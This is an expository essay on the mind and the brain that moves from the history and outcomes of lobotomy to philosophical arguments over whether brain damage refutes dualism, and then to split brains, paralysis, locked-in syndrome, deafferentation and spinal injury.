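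An American comparison from 1951, *A Progress Study of Lobotomized and Control Patients*, favoured the operation and reported significant improvement in 50% to 60% of "appropriately selected" patients with schizophrenia. Since neither study assigned patients randomly, they may disagree because of how patients were selected. Lobotomy may well have helped some people with severe depression and done little for most people with schizophrenia, who made up the majority of patients.

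Physical harm should have been easier to count, but doctors who stopped checking on patients early missed much of it. Hare recorded fits in about 3% of his patients. A 1951 study that Robin cites found epilepsy in 7.8% of patients six months after surgery and 12.3% after two years. About 2% of patients in England and Wales died of the operation, a third of them from bleeding in the brain.

### What relatives noticed

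Leaving hospital is a poor measure of what a person is like. A patient who no longer shouted at night could go home whether she had recovered or had merely stopped minding things, so somebody had to visit her to learn which.

The psychiatrist E. L. Hutton was an unlikely critic of leucotomy. She had helped to report an early British series of eight patients in 1941, and two years later she found no record of harm in a series of 50, although Robin points out that two of the 50 had died. In 1947 she published a study of ten patients based on interviews in their homes. She judged that their intelligence was unimpaired. They were less self-conscious and worried less than before, but they were also less tactful and less affectionate. Two relatives independently said that the patient had lost her or his soul.

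The welcome and unwelcome changes may have been largely the same change. Someone who no longer cares what others think of her will be more at ease in company and will also say hurtful things. The relatives who talked about a soul were trying to describe a person they knew well, and we can't tell from their words whether people have non-physical souls to lose.

Hutton warned, with good reason, that informants can be unreliable and that the illness itself could have caused some of what they described. A mother may compare her daughter with the girl she remembers from ten years earlier, before the illness, and schizophrenia often blunts emotion and drive even without surgery. Hutton also had only ten patients, and no families of unoperated patients for comparison. But she had good reason to want the operation to succeed, which makes her report of its harms more believable than her earlier report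 that there were none.

Maurice Partridge saw similar effects in a larger group of 300 patients, whom he followed personally for between one and a half and three years. In *Results of Leucotomy* (1951), a review of Partridge's book, the psychiatrist Eliot Slater reported that 54 of the 85 patients with mood disorders recovered, and that practically every patient suffered some impairment of personality. Many patients must therefore have had both outcomes. A table that sorts patients into "improved" and "not improved" cannot show both changes in someone whose despair has lifted but who no longer takes much interest in his children.

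The Swedish psychiatrist Gösta Rylander found that lobotomy patients could seem normal when a doctor examined them but react to certain situations quite differently from before. When he asked whether anything unpleasant had changed, they always said no, so a follow-up that relied on asking patients would have found almost no damage to personality. In a 1949 paper cited by Mehta and colleagues, Jay Hoffman described patients as no longer distressed but dull, apathetic and without initiative.

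Not all patients changed in the same way. Strom-Olsen, a colleague of Robin's at Runwell, listed the changes he had seen in 1946, which included apathy and laziness but also aggression, irritability and talking too much. Differences between the patients may explain part of this variation, but differences between the cuts probably explain more. In the standard operation, the surgeon worked through small holes in the skull and could not see which fibres the blade was cutting. Pathologists who later examined the brains found that the position of the cuts varied a great deal.

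*Localized cortical chronic traumatic encephalopathy pathology after single, severe axonal injury* describes the brains of five people with schizophrenia who lived into old age after lobotomy. All five had severe damage at the site of the cut. In front of it, one had healthy white matter, while two had moderate scarring. Cut fibres also die back, so the damage spreads to the thalamus and other places that the blade never touched. "Lobotomy" therefore refers to a range of injuries rather than a single lesion shared by all patients.

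William Scoville, who operated on H.M., tried cutting beneath several areas of the frontal lobes and concluded in 1951 that the choice of area made little difference to the results. Perhaps the benefits came from disturbing a system that all these areas share. But the results would also be roughly the same if much of the improvement came from the attention patients received or from the natural course of their illness.

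### Intelligence and planning

If Hutton was right that her patients' intelligence survived, what had they lost? Psychologists had already faced the same question with epilepsy patients. In Montreal, Donald Hebb tested patients after the surgeon Wilder Penfield had removed large parts of their frontal lobes to stop their seizures. Their scores on standard intelligence tests fell surprisingly little. One young man who lost much of both frontal lobes scored no lower than before the operation, and his behaviour improved.

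That case is weaker support for lobotomy than it looks. Penfield had removed scarred tissue that was causing seizures and disturbing the rest of the brain, so the patient may have gained more than he lost from its removal. Lobotomy cut fibres that, as far as anyone could tell, were healthy. Penfield himself disapproved of operating on the brain to treat mental illness. Hebb also argued that intelligence tests for adults draw heavily on knowledge and habits acquired earlier in life, so a man may keep his vocabulary after losing some of the brain tissue he would need to learn a new trade.

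Later testers found more damage. Asenath Petrie, a psychologist at St George's Hospital in London, tested patients before and after leucotomy. She reported that they became less neurotic and more outgoing, but did somewhat worse on some intelligence tests. In *After Leucotomy* (1952), Slater reviewed her book alongside a study of 205 patients in Boston, in which some 30 researchers took measurements ranging from spinal fluid to sexual behaviour. Earlier results had shown very little pattern, and both studies were attempts to find one.

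One of the more revealing tests was a set of printed mazes devised by the psychologist Stanley Porteus. The person traces a path with a pencil and fails by entering a blind alley, so it helps to look ahead before moving. Porteus found that scores fell after lobotomy. An ordinary vocabulary test doesn't require looking ahead, because each question takes only a few seconds and the examiner supplies the next one. EVR, the accountant who did well on tests and went bankrupt, had much the same trouble looking ahead in everyday life.

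The neurologist Kurt Goldstein made this point in *Prefrontal Lobotomy*, published in Scientific American in 1950, when more than 5,000 Americans had had the operation. Goldstein had spent years studying soldiers with brain wounds. He distinguished concrete behaviour, which responds to whatever is in front of a person, from what he called the abstract attitude. This is the ability to step back from the present situation and consider what is merely possible. He described patients who could drink from a glass of water but could not pretend to drink from an empty one. Someone with this problem can follow a familiar routine well and pass many tests, yet be unable to plan a journey or prepare for a bad winter.

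If Goldstein was right, lobotomy impaired the intellect as well as feeling or drive, because foresight is a kind of thinking. The tests of the time mostly failed to measure it. But a low maze score doesn't prove that a patient can't look ahead, since he may simply not care about blind alleys. To tell whether he lacks foresight or motivation, a psychologist would have to find out whether he does better when something he wants depends on the result, which is possible only if he still wants things.

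### Pain that no longer mattered

Surgeons also performed lobotomies on people with severe chronic pain, often from cancer. Many of these patients said afterwards that the pain was still there but no longer bothered them. They hadn't gone numb, and the pain researchers Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall later pointed out that such patients might complain loudly about a pinprick.

Pain specialists distinguish the sensation of pain, including its location and strength, from its affective component, which is how much it distresses the person. Surgeons later treated chronic pain with cingulotomy, and *The cingulum* reviews several explanations of how that works. One is that the surgery interrupts the fibres that carry the affective component. Another is that patients become easier to distract and no longer dwell on the pain. If the second explanation is right, the pain could be just as distressing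 whenever a patient attends to it. What patients said fits the first explanation somewhat better, although someone who was no longer bothered by anything might say the same.

Pain normally makes people do things, such as calling a nurse or refusing to get out of bed. If these patients' reports were accurate, the sensation stayed much as it was but had less effect on what they did. The sensation alone had never been enough to explain their behaviour, which had also depended on their minding the pain.

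Much the same goes for strength and intelligence. Suppose the woman who moved the boulder had already had a lobotomy. She might still be able to explain how a lever works, and there might be nothing wrong with her arms. But she could sit down beside the path and stay there, because it didn't occur to her to look for a bar or because she no longer cared whether the path was clear. Anyone who predicted her behavior from her IQ and her muscles would be wrong. Saying that thought was holding her back wouldn't help either, unless we also said whether she had failed to think of the lever or had thought of it and had no wish to get up.

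In 1947, the British authorities described the purpose of leucotomy as breaking the connection between a patient's thoughts and emotions. But people need that connection for most of what they do. Worry can keep a depressed man awake for months, but it also makes him pay the rent. A surgeon cutting blind could hardly expect to remove the harmful effects of worry and leave the useful ones.

Most people who had the operation for pain had never been mentally ill, so schizophrenia can't explain why some of them became listless and indifferent after surgery. But many were dying and had been taking large doses of morphine, and either could make a person apathetic. The fairest comparison would have been with patients who had the same cancer and took the same drugs but didn't have the operation.

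## Whether brain damage rules out a non-physical mind

Many lobotomy patients lost foresight, tact or affection after a surgeon cut fibres in their brains. Substance dualists believe that such qualities belong to a non-physical mind, or soul, which a surgeon cannot cut. They therefore have to explain why the operation affected more than a patient's senses and movements.

### The argument from neural dependence

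The philosopher Paul Churchland gave a well-known version of this objection in his 1984 textbook *Matter and Consciousness*. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that reasoning, emotion and consciousness take place in a non-physical mind, which depends on the brain only to supply sensations and carry out decisions.
2. Damaging or drugging the brain might then blind or paralyse people, but it should leave their reasoning, emotion and consciousness more or less alone.
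3. In fact, damage and drugs readily impair all three.
4. So there is no such mind.

Augustine's *Does Consciousness Depend on the Brain?* quotes Churchland's examples, which include alcohol, senile degeneration, caffeine and a sharp blow to the head. General anaesthesia is probably the best example because it removes everything at once. Olson's *The Dualist Project and the Remote-Control Objection* (2021) compares the soul in premise 1 to someone operating a drone by remote control. If the drone's camera and receiver broke, the operator could no longer see through it or steer it, but she would still be awake. Patients don't normally wake from an anaesthetic and report that they were thinking throughout the operation without sensing anything. A dualist could say that they did think but forgot it, but then memory would depend on the brain, which premise 1 also excludes.

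In *The Argument from Brain Damage Vindicated*, Gennaro and Fishman (2015) defend the "dependence thesis" that nobody can have conscious experiences without a working brain. Materialists who think that thoughts are brain activity accept this thesis, but it does not require materialism. Property dualists, who believe that experiences have non-physical properties but still need a brain, also accept it. Gennaro and Fishman use the thesis to argue that nobody survives death. They suspect that the mind is identical to the brain, but they leave that question open.

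Brain damage shows that thinking causally depends on the brain, but it takes a further argument to show that brain activity constitutes thinking. *Split Brains*, by Hershenov and Taylor, describes the view of the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who points out that brain activity depends on the heart and lungs, yet nobody concludes that it is heart and lung activity.

### Lycan's defence of dualism

Lycan (2009), in *Giving Dualism its Due*, replies to Churchland on the dualists' behalf, even though he has been a materialist for forty years and says he can't take dualism very seriously. He objects to the word "only" in premise 1, asking what dualist ever said that the mind needs the brain only for sensation and movement. Descartes knew that mental life depends on the brain in detail. If dualists don't hold the view that Churchland refutes, his argument doesn't count against dualism.

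That is a little too generous to dualists. Olson attributes something very like premise 1 to Plato, and people who expect to think clearly after death, with no brain and no special help, seem to believe it too. But Lycan is right that a dualist doesn't have to believe it.

He suggests that the brain might convert signals for a soul and also help it think. The light that reaches the eye carries far less information than the scene a person experiences, so the brain may have to do an enormous amount of processing before it passes anything on. As for thinking, most people can't do complicated reasoning without a physical calculator, and perhaps a soul can't do it without a brain. If so, a stroke could ruin someone's reasoning by damaging the tool the soul needs for it.

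The comparison of the brain to a calculator that the soul uses fits some patients well. EVR, the accountant who took hours to choose a restaurant, might have had a soul that lacked a tool for weighing options. The comparison fits anaesthesia badly, because a person whose calculator breaks can notice and be annoyed, while an anaesthetised patient does neither. Gennaro and Fishman also describe stroke patients who deny that a paralysed arm is even weak and say they must have slept on it. To explain these cases, a defender of the soul would have to say that the brain supplies the soul's awareness of its own problems, which is much more than a calculator does.

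Churchland also complained that dualism explains almost nothing, while neuroscience explains a great deal. Lycan answers that dualism competes with materialism, another philosophical theory that doesn't explain much by itself. A dualist can accept everything neuroscientists have found out about H.M.'s memory. But Lycan concedes that materialism better explains why facts about the brain matter so much to the mind.

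He worries most about the objection that nobody has a good model of how a non-physical thing could move a physical one. He replies that nobody has a good theory of causation in general, and that a dualist could make the problem easier by giving the soul a location, in the head behind the eyes. He admits that the resulting picture is implausible, but he thinks this is only because dualism was implausible to begin with, so the evidence from brain damage hasn't weakened it much.

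### James and the transmission theory

The psychologist William James had approached the problem differently in *Human Immortality*, a lecture published in 1898. He accepted for the sake of argument that thought is a function of the brain, then asked what kind of function it was. A kettle produces steam, while the trigger of a crossbow only releases the string. Coloured glass transmits light from elsewhere, and the keys of an organ let air into the pipes without making it. James argued that each brain might work like the glass, letting through a limited and coloured portion of a consciousness that already exists.

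Scientists observe that thought changes when the brain changes. William James pointed out that this would be true whether the brain produces consciousness or transmits it. He thought production was no simpler than transmission, since nobody could say how a brain produces consciousness.

Gennaro and Fishman object that if the brain filters the mind, damaging the brain should improve people's mental abilities, but it impairs them. This is a fair objection to the view that the brain only holds the mind back. But James supposed that the brain obstructs the mind least when it is fully active, so on his version damage could increase the obstruction.

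Augustine argues that a brain that only transmitted thought would not need to become more complex as thought did, since a chimpanzee and a human can use the same typewriter. Dualists can reply that a simpler brain limits what a soul can do. Hershenov and Taylor quote the philosopher Peter Unger, who thinks that cats and people have equally rich souls but compares the human brain to a grand piano and the cat's to a kazoo.

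Augustine takes a more serious objection from the philosopher Corliss Lamont. If someone smashes a red glass, the light continues but is no longer red. Similarly, whatever outlived Phineas Gage's brain would be mind in general, with nothing left of Gage. James partly admitted this. He said that our limitations seem to make us who we are, and he left the problem to later lecturers.

The philosopher Stephen Braude tries to show that brain damage doesn't rule out a non-physical mind by comparing the mind to a laptop in a docking station. A power surge can damage the laptop while it is plugged in, even though it could have run on its battery. Gennaro and Fishman reply that we know laptops have batteries, but nobody has found another source of power for the mind.

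William James believed that some mediums knew things they could not have learned through their senses, and that the theory that the brain transmits the mind explained this better than the theory that the brain produces it. A single well-documented case would matter a great deal, because the two theories otherwise agree about everything doctors observe. But the philosopher C. D. Broad, himself an unusual kind of dualist, wrote in 1925 that the theory that the body is a mere instrument of the mind was hard to reconcile with ordinary facts, and he doubted whether any well-established paranormal case required it.

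### Swinburne's light bulb

The philosopher Richard Swinburne accepts that the soul needs the brain. Swinburne (2009), in *Substance Dualism*, argues that each person on Earth consists of a physical body and a non-physical soul. The review *The Evolution of the Soul by Richard Swinburne* quotes his comparison of the soul to a light bulb and the brain to its socket. The bulb goes dark when someone switches off the current, so the comparison explains anaesthesia, which Lycan's calculator does not.

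Swinburne (2021), in *Response to Essays on Are We Bodies or Souls?*, describes the body as the soul's "normal sustaining cause" and says that God could sustain the soul in some other way. On this view, the soul would normally stop working when the brain did. Swinburne disagrees with Gennaro and Fishman about whether God might intervene to sustain it, and brain scans could not settle that disagreement.

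Olson calls this view electric dualism and thinks it has a different weakness: it doesn't explain why brain activity causes thinking in the soul and not in the brain. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz argued that no physical mechanism could produce thought, so something non-physical must do the thinking. Swinburne can't use that argument, because he believes that physical activity in the brain does produce thought. An electrician can explain why a bulb lights up and its socket doesn't by pointing to the thin filament that gets hot, but dualists have no comparable explanation of why the soul thinks and the brain doesn't.

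Olson suggests that dualists could say body and soul think only together, as two singers perform a duet. Neither could think alone, so it would be no mystery that the brain can't. But then the soul doesn't think, and nobody knows what it does instead. Olson has never come across a dualist who holds this view.

### What the evidence does to each view

Gennaro and Fishman also put their argument in terms of probability. They say the effects of brain damage are very likely if the mind depends entirely on the brain, and very unlikely if the mind can work independently of it. We can use made-up numbers to see how strong this argument is.

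Suppose a student considers three views: materialism, an independent soul that uses the brain only for sensation and movement, and a dependent soul that works only through the brain. She learns that brain damage impairs memory, judgement and feeling. For each view, she multiplies her initial confidence by how likely the evidence would be if that view were true. She then divides each result by their total, 0.59, so that her new confidences add up to 100%.

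| View (all figures invented) | Confidence before | Probability of the evidence | Product | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materialism | 40% | 0.95 | 0.38 | 64.4% |
| Independent soul | 40% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 3.4% |
| Dependent soul | 20% | 0.95 | 0.19 | 32.2% |

The student now thinks an independent soul is very unlikely, but she is more confident in a dependent soul than she was before. She still thinks materialism is twice as likely as a dependent soul, because the evidence is equally likely on both views. More evidence from lesions would not change that ratio. Her confidence in dualism as a whole falls from 60% to about 36%, because much of it came from her initial confidence in the independent soul.

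She needs some other reason to choose between materialism and a dependent soul, and the usual one is simplicity. Suppose she dislikes adding a new kind of thing to the world, and so starts with 58% for materialism, 40% for the independent soul and 2% for the dependent one. The same evidence then takes her to about 93%, 3% and 3%. Materialism was 29 times as likely as the dependent soul before the evidence from brain damage and still is, so her preference between those two comes only from simplicity.

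Philosophers disagree about how much simplicity should count. Gennaro and Fishman think that anyone who adds a soul has to justify it. Lycan agrees that the simpler theory is more likely to be true, but only when nearly all other things are equal. He thinks they aren't, because dualists can point to many features that seem to distinguish a pain from a brain event, and materialists haven't yet persuaded them that the differences are only apparent.

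Another problem with the dependent soul is that nothing in the idea of a soul implies that it needs a brain, so the dualist has to add this assumption. This removes much of what made souls attractive because, as Olson points out, people with such souls would cease to exist at death if nature took its course.

### When damage changes what a person wants

A dualist who thinks of the brain as the soul's instrument should expect brain damage to garble what people say and do without changing what they care about. In the same way, a pianist's Chopin will sound wrong on a piano with broken strings, but she will still want to play it.

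Broad imagined a cheerful, kindly man who becomes morose and homicidal after a head injury. He asked whether we must say that the man is as kindly as ever and that his brain forces him to express his kindness by attacking people. If so, we could never know what anyone's character was really like.

The man who was injured in a sawmill as a boy felt guilty about his behaviour but could not stop it, which is roughly how someone with a faulty instrument would feel. But when relatives found leucotomy patients less affectionate, the patients did not usually protest that they felt as much love as before and couldn't express it. Gennaro and Fishman point out that dualists can't easily dismiss what patients notice about their own minds, because dualists rely on introspection when they argue that the mind doesn't seem physical.

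Gennaro and Fishman also cite studies of people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. These people were more inclined than others to judge attempted murder morally acceptable. Their values may have changed, or they may no longer have felt the alarm that most people feel at the thought of someone being killed. A faulty connection to the body would not easily explain either change, since the task was to make a judgement.

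Swinburne gives what is probably the dualist's best answer in *Does Brain Science Disprove the Soul?* (O'Connor, Swinburne and Porter, 2012), a discussion with the philosopher Timothy O'Connor. He says that the brain causes desires and that the person then chooses which of them to act on. People have always known that someone who hasn't eaten for a day will want food, and nobody took hunger to disprove the soul. On this view, frontal damage changes which desires a person has and how strong they are, while the soul goes on choosing among them. The soul may then choose badly without having become worse, just as a judge who hears only the prosecution may convict an innocent man without having become unjust. The answer also covers patients who became listless, because a soul that receives no desire to get up has little to choose between.

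This is much better than saying that the homicidal man is secretly kind. But Swinburne describes the choice as between temptation and what a person believes to be good, and brain damage seems to alter beliefs about what is good too. The judge would then have lost her knowledge of the law along with half the evidence. Swinburne could say that these beliefs also come partly from the brain, but that would leave the soul with little except a power to choose, which would be the same in Gage before and after the explosion. Broad thought that what remained was too abstract to deserve to be called a mind.

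Swinburne adds that neuroscientists have never shown that people inevitably act on their desires. That may be true, but a materialist can accept it, so it doesn't help show that there is a soul.

### Split brains

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech and the right hand, and it receives what the eyes see to the right of where they are looking. The right hemisphere controls the left hand and receives what the eyes see to the left.

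If an experimenter briefly shows a split-brain patient a picture of a house on the left, the patient can't name it but can draw it with the left hand. In one of Roger Sperry's experiments, a patient saw a dollar sign on the left and a question mark on the right. The patient drew the dollar sign with the left hand, then said it was a question mark. The patient could also use the left hand to pick out an object that hand had touched an hour earlier, while denying knowing anything about it.

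The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that a split-brain patient has two streams of consciousness, each unaware of the other. Some of his critics replied that only the speaking hemisphere is conscious. Parfit thought this unlikely, because people who have lost that hemisphere respond much as the silent one does in split-brain experiments, and nobody thinks they are automatons. Hershenov and Taylor, however, cite the philosophers James Moor and Christine Korsgaard, who note that split-brain patients rarely get in their own way as two people sharing a body would. That suggests there is one agent, but it doesn't prove there is one stream of consciousness, because two streams could work together smoothly if they shared a body, a past and most of their aims.

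Recent studies have examined how much of the corpus callosum, which connects the brain's hemispheres, must remain to prevent signs of disconnection. *No Disconnection Syndrome after Near-Complete Callosotomy* (Bien, Sporns and colleagues, 2025) compared three patients whose corpus callosum had been surgically cut in full with a fourth who still had the splenium, the section at the back. Anatomists had linked different sections to different kinds of information, so the team expected the fourth patient to fail some tests and pass others. That patient passed tests of vision, touch, spatial ability and language, while the other three showed the usual signs of disconnection.

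One patient may be unusual, and some earlier patients who kept a third of the splenium could transfer only visual information. But brain scans support the result. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* reports that activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated in patients with partial cuts, even when only a centimetre of the splenium was left. Most of this coordination disappeared after complete cuts.

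Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, an announcement from the University of California, Santa Barbara, presents the work as showing that a few fibres can unify consciousness, but the researchers measured whether information crossed between the hemispheres and whether their activity was coordinated. Even coordinated activity can mislead, since some networks for sensation and movement still looked integrated after complete cuts, although the patients' behaviour showed disconnection, according to an abstract for a Cognitive Neuroscience Society meeting. The researchers therefore scanned eight patients while they watched a film, to test whether two hemispheres that receive the same input can look connected when they aren't.

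If the operation does divide consciousness, dualists have to say whether it also creates a second soul. They have traditionally held that the soul has no parts, so a surgeon can't split it. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that a single soul can't have a divided consciousness either, because a soul must be aware of all its experiences together.

Hershenov and Taylor say that cutting the connection between the brain's hemispheres doesn't rule out a non-physical mind, because one soul can have both of the resulting streams of consciousness. Suppose that activity in the right hemisphere gives the soul the thought of a dollar sign, and activity in the left gives it the thought of a question mark. To compare the two, the soul would need a third thought about both, which requires brain activity that draws on both hemispheres. After the cut there is no such activity, so the soul has each thought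 but can't bring them together. Hershenov and Taylor compare this to forgetting a name, which doesn't make anyone suspect that the person has a new soul.

The comparison with forgetting is imperfect, because someone who forgets a name loses it for a while, whereas the split-brain patient seems to know and not know about the dollar sign at the same moment. Still, the reply is consistent, and it shows that split brains don't refute every kind of soul. It does this by making the soul passive: Hershenov and Taylor compare the soul to a mirror of what happens in the brain, so the brain determines which thoughts occur and which of them are connected.

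One argument for a soul is that it provides a single thinker. A brain, like a cloud, has no exact edge, so for any lump of tissue that could count as the brain, there is another that differs by one atom. If one such lump can think, then billions of overlapping lumps are thinking in the same head. One soul attached to all of them would avoid this. But the same puzzle applies to clouds, and we can count clouds without supposing that each has a soul.

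## What happens to the mind when the body is lost or silenced

A blow to the head can change someone's memory or character. A man who loses a leg usually keeps both, although a leg weighs several times as much as a brain. This difference is one of the main reasons for calling the brain, and not the whole body, the seat of the mind. We can call the reasoning behind it the asymmetry argument:

1. Damage to a small part of the brain can change a person's memory, character or will to act.
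2. People can lose the use of nearly all the rest of the body and keep their minds mostly as they were.
3. So the mind depends on the brain in a way that it does not depend on the rest of the body.

Together, the two premises resemble a double dissociation, but the conclusion is vague about what "in a way" means, since nobody keeps a mind for long without a heart or a liver. The word "mostly" also matters a lot, because paralysis, numbness and amputation each take away something different. A mind that survives one of them might not survive all three at once.

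### Thinking while paralysed

Curare, an arrow poison from the Amazon rainforest, stops motor nerves from working the muscles. Victorian physiologists used it to keep animals still during experiments, and many assumed that it also dulled pain. The French physiologist Claude Bernard had good reasons to doubt this, according to *Making the anaesthetised animal into a boundary object*, a history of an 1875 British inquiry into animal experiments. When he kept the drug out of one of a frog's limbs, that limb still reacted to a pinprick. He also cited survivors of curare poisoning who said they had been conscious throughout.

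The question came up again in the 1940s, when anaesthetists began using curare in surgery. In 1947 the American anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues inject him with enough curare to paralyse him completely while they ventilated his lungs. He stayed conscious and could later describe what had happened around him.

Researchers can also let a paralysed volunteer answer questions by inflating a tight cuff around one arm before the injection, which keeps the drug out of the hand, much as Bernard kept it out of the frog's limb. In 1993 Topulos, Lansing and Banzett reported that completely paralysed volunteers answered promptly and used a branching questionnaire to say what they needed. The volunteers noticed when the experimenter misunderstood an answer and corrected the mistake. *How Thinking is Not Like Dancing* (2010), a post on a philosophy blog, quotes these results and points out that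 a paralysed person can't dance but can still think. *Visual experiences during paralysis* describes another experiment, in which six paralysed volunteers took part in a study of humour.

Being paralysed while awake can still be dreadful. Schuller, Voss and Barry (2024), in *Awake Total Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers*, described the experiences of ten anaesthesia providers who had each received two paralysing drugs. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, an overview of such experiments, quotes some of their descriptions. One drug caused "a profound heaviness throughout the body", while the other felt like "lying comfortably at rest". One volunteer thought they were about to die, despite knowing exactly what was happening. The volunteers could still think when they couldn't move, but the paralysis could change their mood within seconds.

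Paralysis also substantially lowered the same volunteers' scores on a monitor that hospitals use to judge how deeply a patient is anaesthetised, even though they were awake. The scores run from 100, for someone fully awake, down to 0. In an earlier experiment on three awake volunteers, one person's score fell as low as 9 during paralysis. The monitor apparently relies partly on facial muscle activity. Similar errors could affect other attempts to detect consciousness from electrical recordings when the person can't be asked.

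Paralysing drugs block signals on their way to the muscles, but not those coming back from the skin, lungs and heart. *Respiratory sensations, cardiovascular control, kinaesthesia and transcranial stimulation during paralysis in humans* describes an experiment in which three totally paralysed people rated how breathless they felt as carbon dioxide built up in their blood. The volunteers could still feel their bodies during the paralysis, which lasted a few hours at most.

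### Locked-in syndrome

A person with locked-in syndrome may be unable to move for decades. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, attribute the condition to lesions in the midbrain and the front of the pons, two parts of the brainstem, which lies between the brain's hemispheres and the spinal cord. Most patients can still move their eyes or blink, and use these movements to spell out words.

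Locked-in syndrome is caused by a lesion in the brain, so it also shows that the first premise holds for only some brain tissue. A stroke in the front of the pons can stop nearly all voluntary movement without affecting memory or character, while a stroke elsewhere can impair memory and character but spare movement. In 2008 the psychologist Caroline Schnakers and her colleagues gave ten locked-in patients tests they could answer with their eyes. Patients with damage only in the brainstem did about as well as healthy people, and problems occurred mainly in those who also had damage elsewhere in the brain.

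Many locked-in people also say that their lives are good. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a survey in which 72% of 65 patients said they were happy and 82% were satisfied with their personal relationships. But only 21% spent most of the day on activities they thought important, and 40% were dissatisfied with their social lives. 58% would not want doctors to revive them if their hearts stopped, and 7% wanted euthanasia. These answers can be consistent, since someone may be content with her life and still not want to go through another medical emergency.

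The survey probably missed some of the unhappiest people. The researchers invited 168 members of a French patients' association, but only 65 returned usable answers. Of those, 47 (72%) were happy and 18 were not. The true figure for all 168 could be anywhere from 28%, if the other 103 members were all unhappy, to 89%, if they were all happy. It is probably below 72%, because patients who were in despair, or who had nobody willing to sit and read them the questions, were surely less likely to reply. How far below can't be determined from the survey.

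Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, compared 39 patients' answers from 2007 and 2013. Nearly three quarters reported a quality of life that had stayed the same or improved, and how disabled they had been in 2007 did not predict how they felt six years later. These results may be too favourable, because patients who died before 2013 could not answer. Still, relatives and carers tend to rate these patients' lives as worse than the patients do, as Yoshiki and colleagues point out, so a healthy person's guess is a poor guide to how the patients feel.

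The asymmetry argument relies more on these patients' ability to hold and report opinions than on the opinions being cheerful. A person could be happy after a profound change of character, as some relatives thought lobotomy patients were.

### Losing the feeling of the body

When Ian Waterman, whom scientists usually call IW, was 19, a viral illness destroyed the large nerve fibres that carry touch and proprioception (the sense of where one's limbs are and how they are moving) but spared his motor nerves. *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference* reports that from the neck down he could no longer feel pressure, light touch, position or movement, though he could still feel pain and temperature. *The importance of visual control and biomechanics* reports that later tests found his sense of pain was impaired too.

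At first Waterman could not control his movements at all, even though his brain could still send orders and his muscles could still respond. This would not have happened if the body only carried out the brain's orders. The woman who levered the boulder shifted her grip without thinking when she felt the bar slipping in her palms, whereas Waterman would have had to see it slip.

*Control of wrist movement in deafferented man* describes a man who lost feeling from his body and taught himself to move again over several years by watching his limbs and planning each action. He has to think even about sitting upright. When he has a head cold, he has to stay in bed because he can't concentrate enough to move. People normally don't need this effort because they can feel their bodies.

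His recovery is unusual. *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements* compares him with a woman known as GL, who has a similar loss and never walked unaided again because it was too demanding. Unlike GL, he can still feel his neck muscles, which gives him a good deal of information about his balance, so it would be unfair to credit the difference to his determination.

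Losing this feeling changed Waterman's mind as well as his movements, in at least one respect. Psychologists sometimes show people pictures of hands at odd angles and ask whether each is a left or a right hand. People answer more slowly when it would be awkward to put their own hand in that position, which *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes as evidence that they imagine moving it. *The Effect of Chronic Deafferentation on Mental Imagery* reports that the position of Waterman's own hands did not affect his answers, though hand position did affect the answers of right-handed people with normal feeling. He was also more accurate than they were. So signals from the hands normally influence this kind of imagining, but Waterman did not need them to do the task well.

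### Spinal injury and emotion

The second premise seems most likely to fail for emotion. In the 1880s William James proposed that an emotion is the feeling of changes in the body. On his view, a frightened man's fear consists of feeling himself tremble and his heart pound, so the fear does not cause the trembling. The spinal cord carries many of the signals about these changes to the brain. If James was right, a spinal cord injury should dull a person's emotions, and an injury nearer the head should dull them more.

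The psychologist George Hohmann, who had a spinal injury himself, interviewed other injured men and reported in 1966 that their anger and fear had become duller, especially after high injuries. But the men were comparing their present feelings with what they remembered from before the injury. They were also older, and most had lost jobs or sports that used to excite them. Such losses could also explain why the dulling was greater after high injuries, since a man with a high injury loses more of his former life as well as more sensation.

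In 1988 Kathleen Chwalisz and her colleagues compared people with spinal injuries to uninjured people and found little loss of emotion. Later results are more mixed. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) discusses an experiment by Pistoia and colleagues on people whose spinal cords no longer carried signals past the injury. They recognised emotions in other people's faces as well as uninjured people did, but had difficulty rating their own emotional responses to frightening or angry scenes. A 2019 study by Guadagni and colleagues, cited in *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, found that patients were more likely to reason about what someone else felt than to share the feeling.

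Grief, pain and medication could each produce some of these effects. *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution* argues that researchers have been too quick to attribute them all to grief. As evidence, it cites the generally greater changes in emotion and thinking after higher and more complete injuries, though it acknowledges that few studies have separated patients by type of injury.

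Even a complete spinal injury doesn't isolate the brain from the body's emotional reactions. The vagus nerve runs from the heart and gut to the brain without passing through the spinal cord, adrenaline still circulates in the blood, and a patient can still feel her face flush. This makes it hard to refute James by studying these patients. If they feel fear as strongly as before, he could say that the remaining signals are enough. The evidence suggests that feedback from the body adds something to certain emotions, perhaps mainly fear and anger, but it falls far short of showing that people stop having emotions without that feedback.

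### Missing limbs

According to one theory, people recognise actions by internally imitating them. Someone watching a friend pour tea would know what the friend is doing because the parts of her own brain that move the arm rehearse the movement. Theories of embodied cognition often rely on this idea. People born without arms provide a test, because they have never poured tea with a hand and have no such movement to rehearse.

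*Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* summarises a 2016 study by Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza and related work, which found that people born without normal arms identify hand actions as quickly and accurately as others do, make the same kinds of error and use very similar brain networks. It also reports that some people who have been unable to move their faces since birth recognise facial expressions perfectly well. So imitation isn't necessary for recognising actions or expressions. People who can imitate may still do so, though, and those who can't may have developed unusually good visual skills to compensate.

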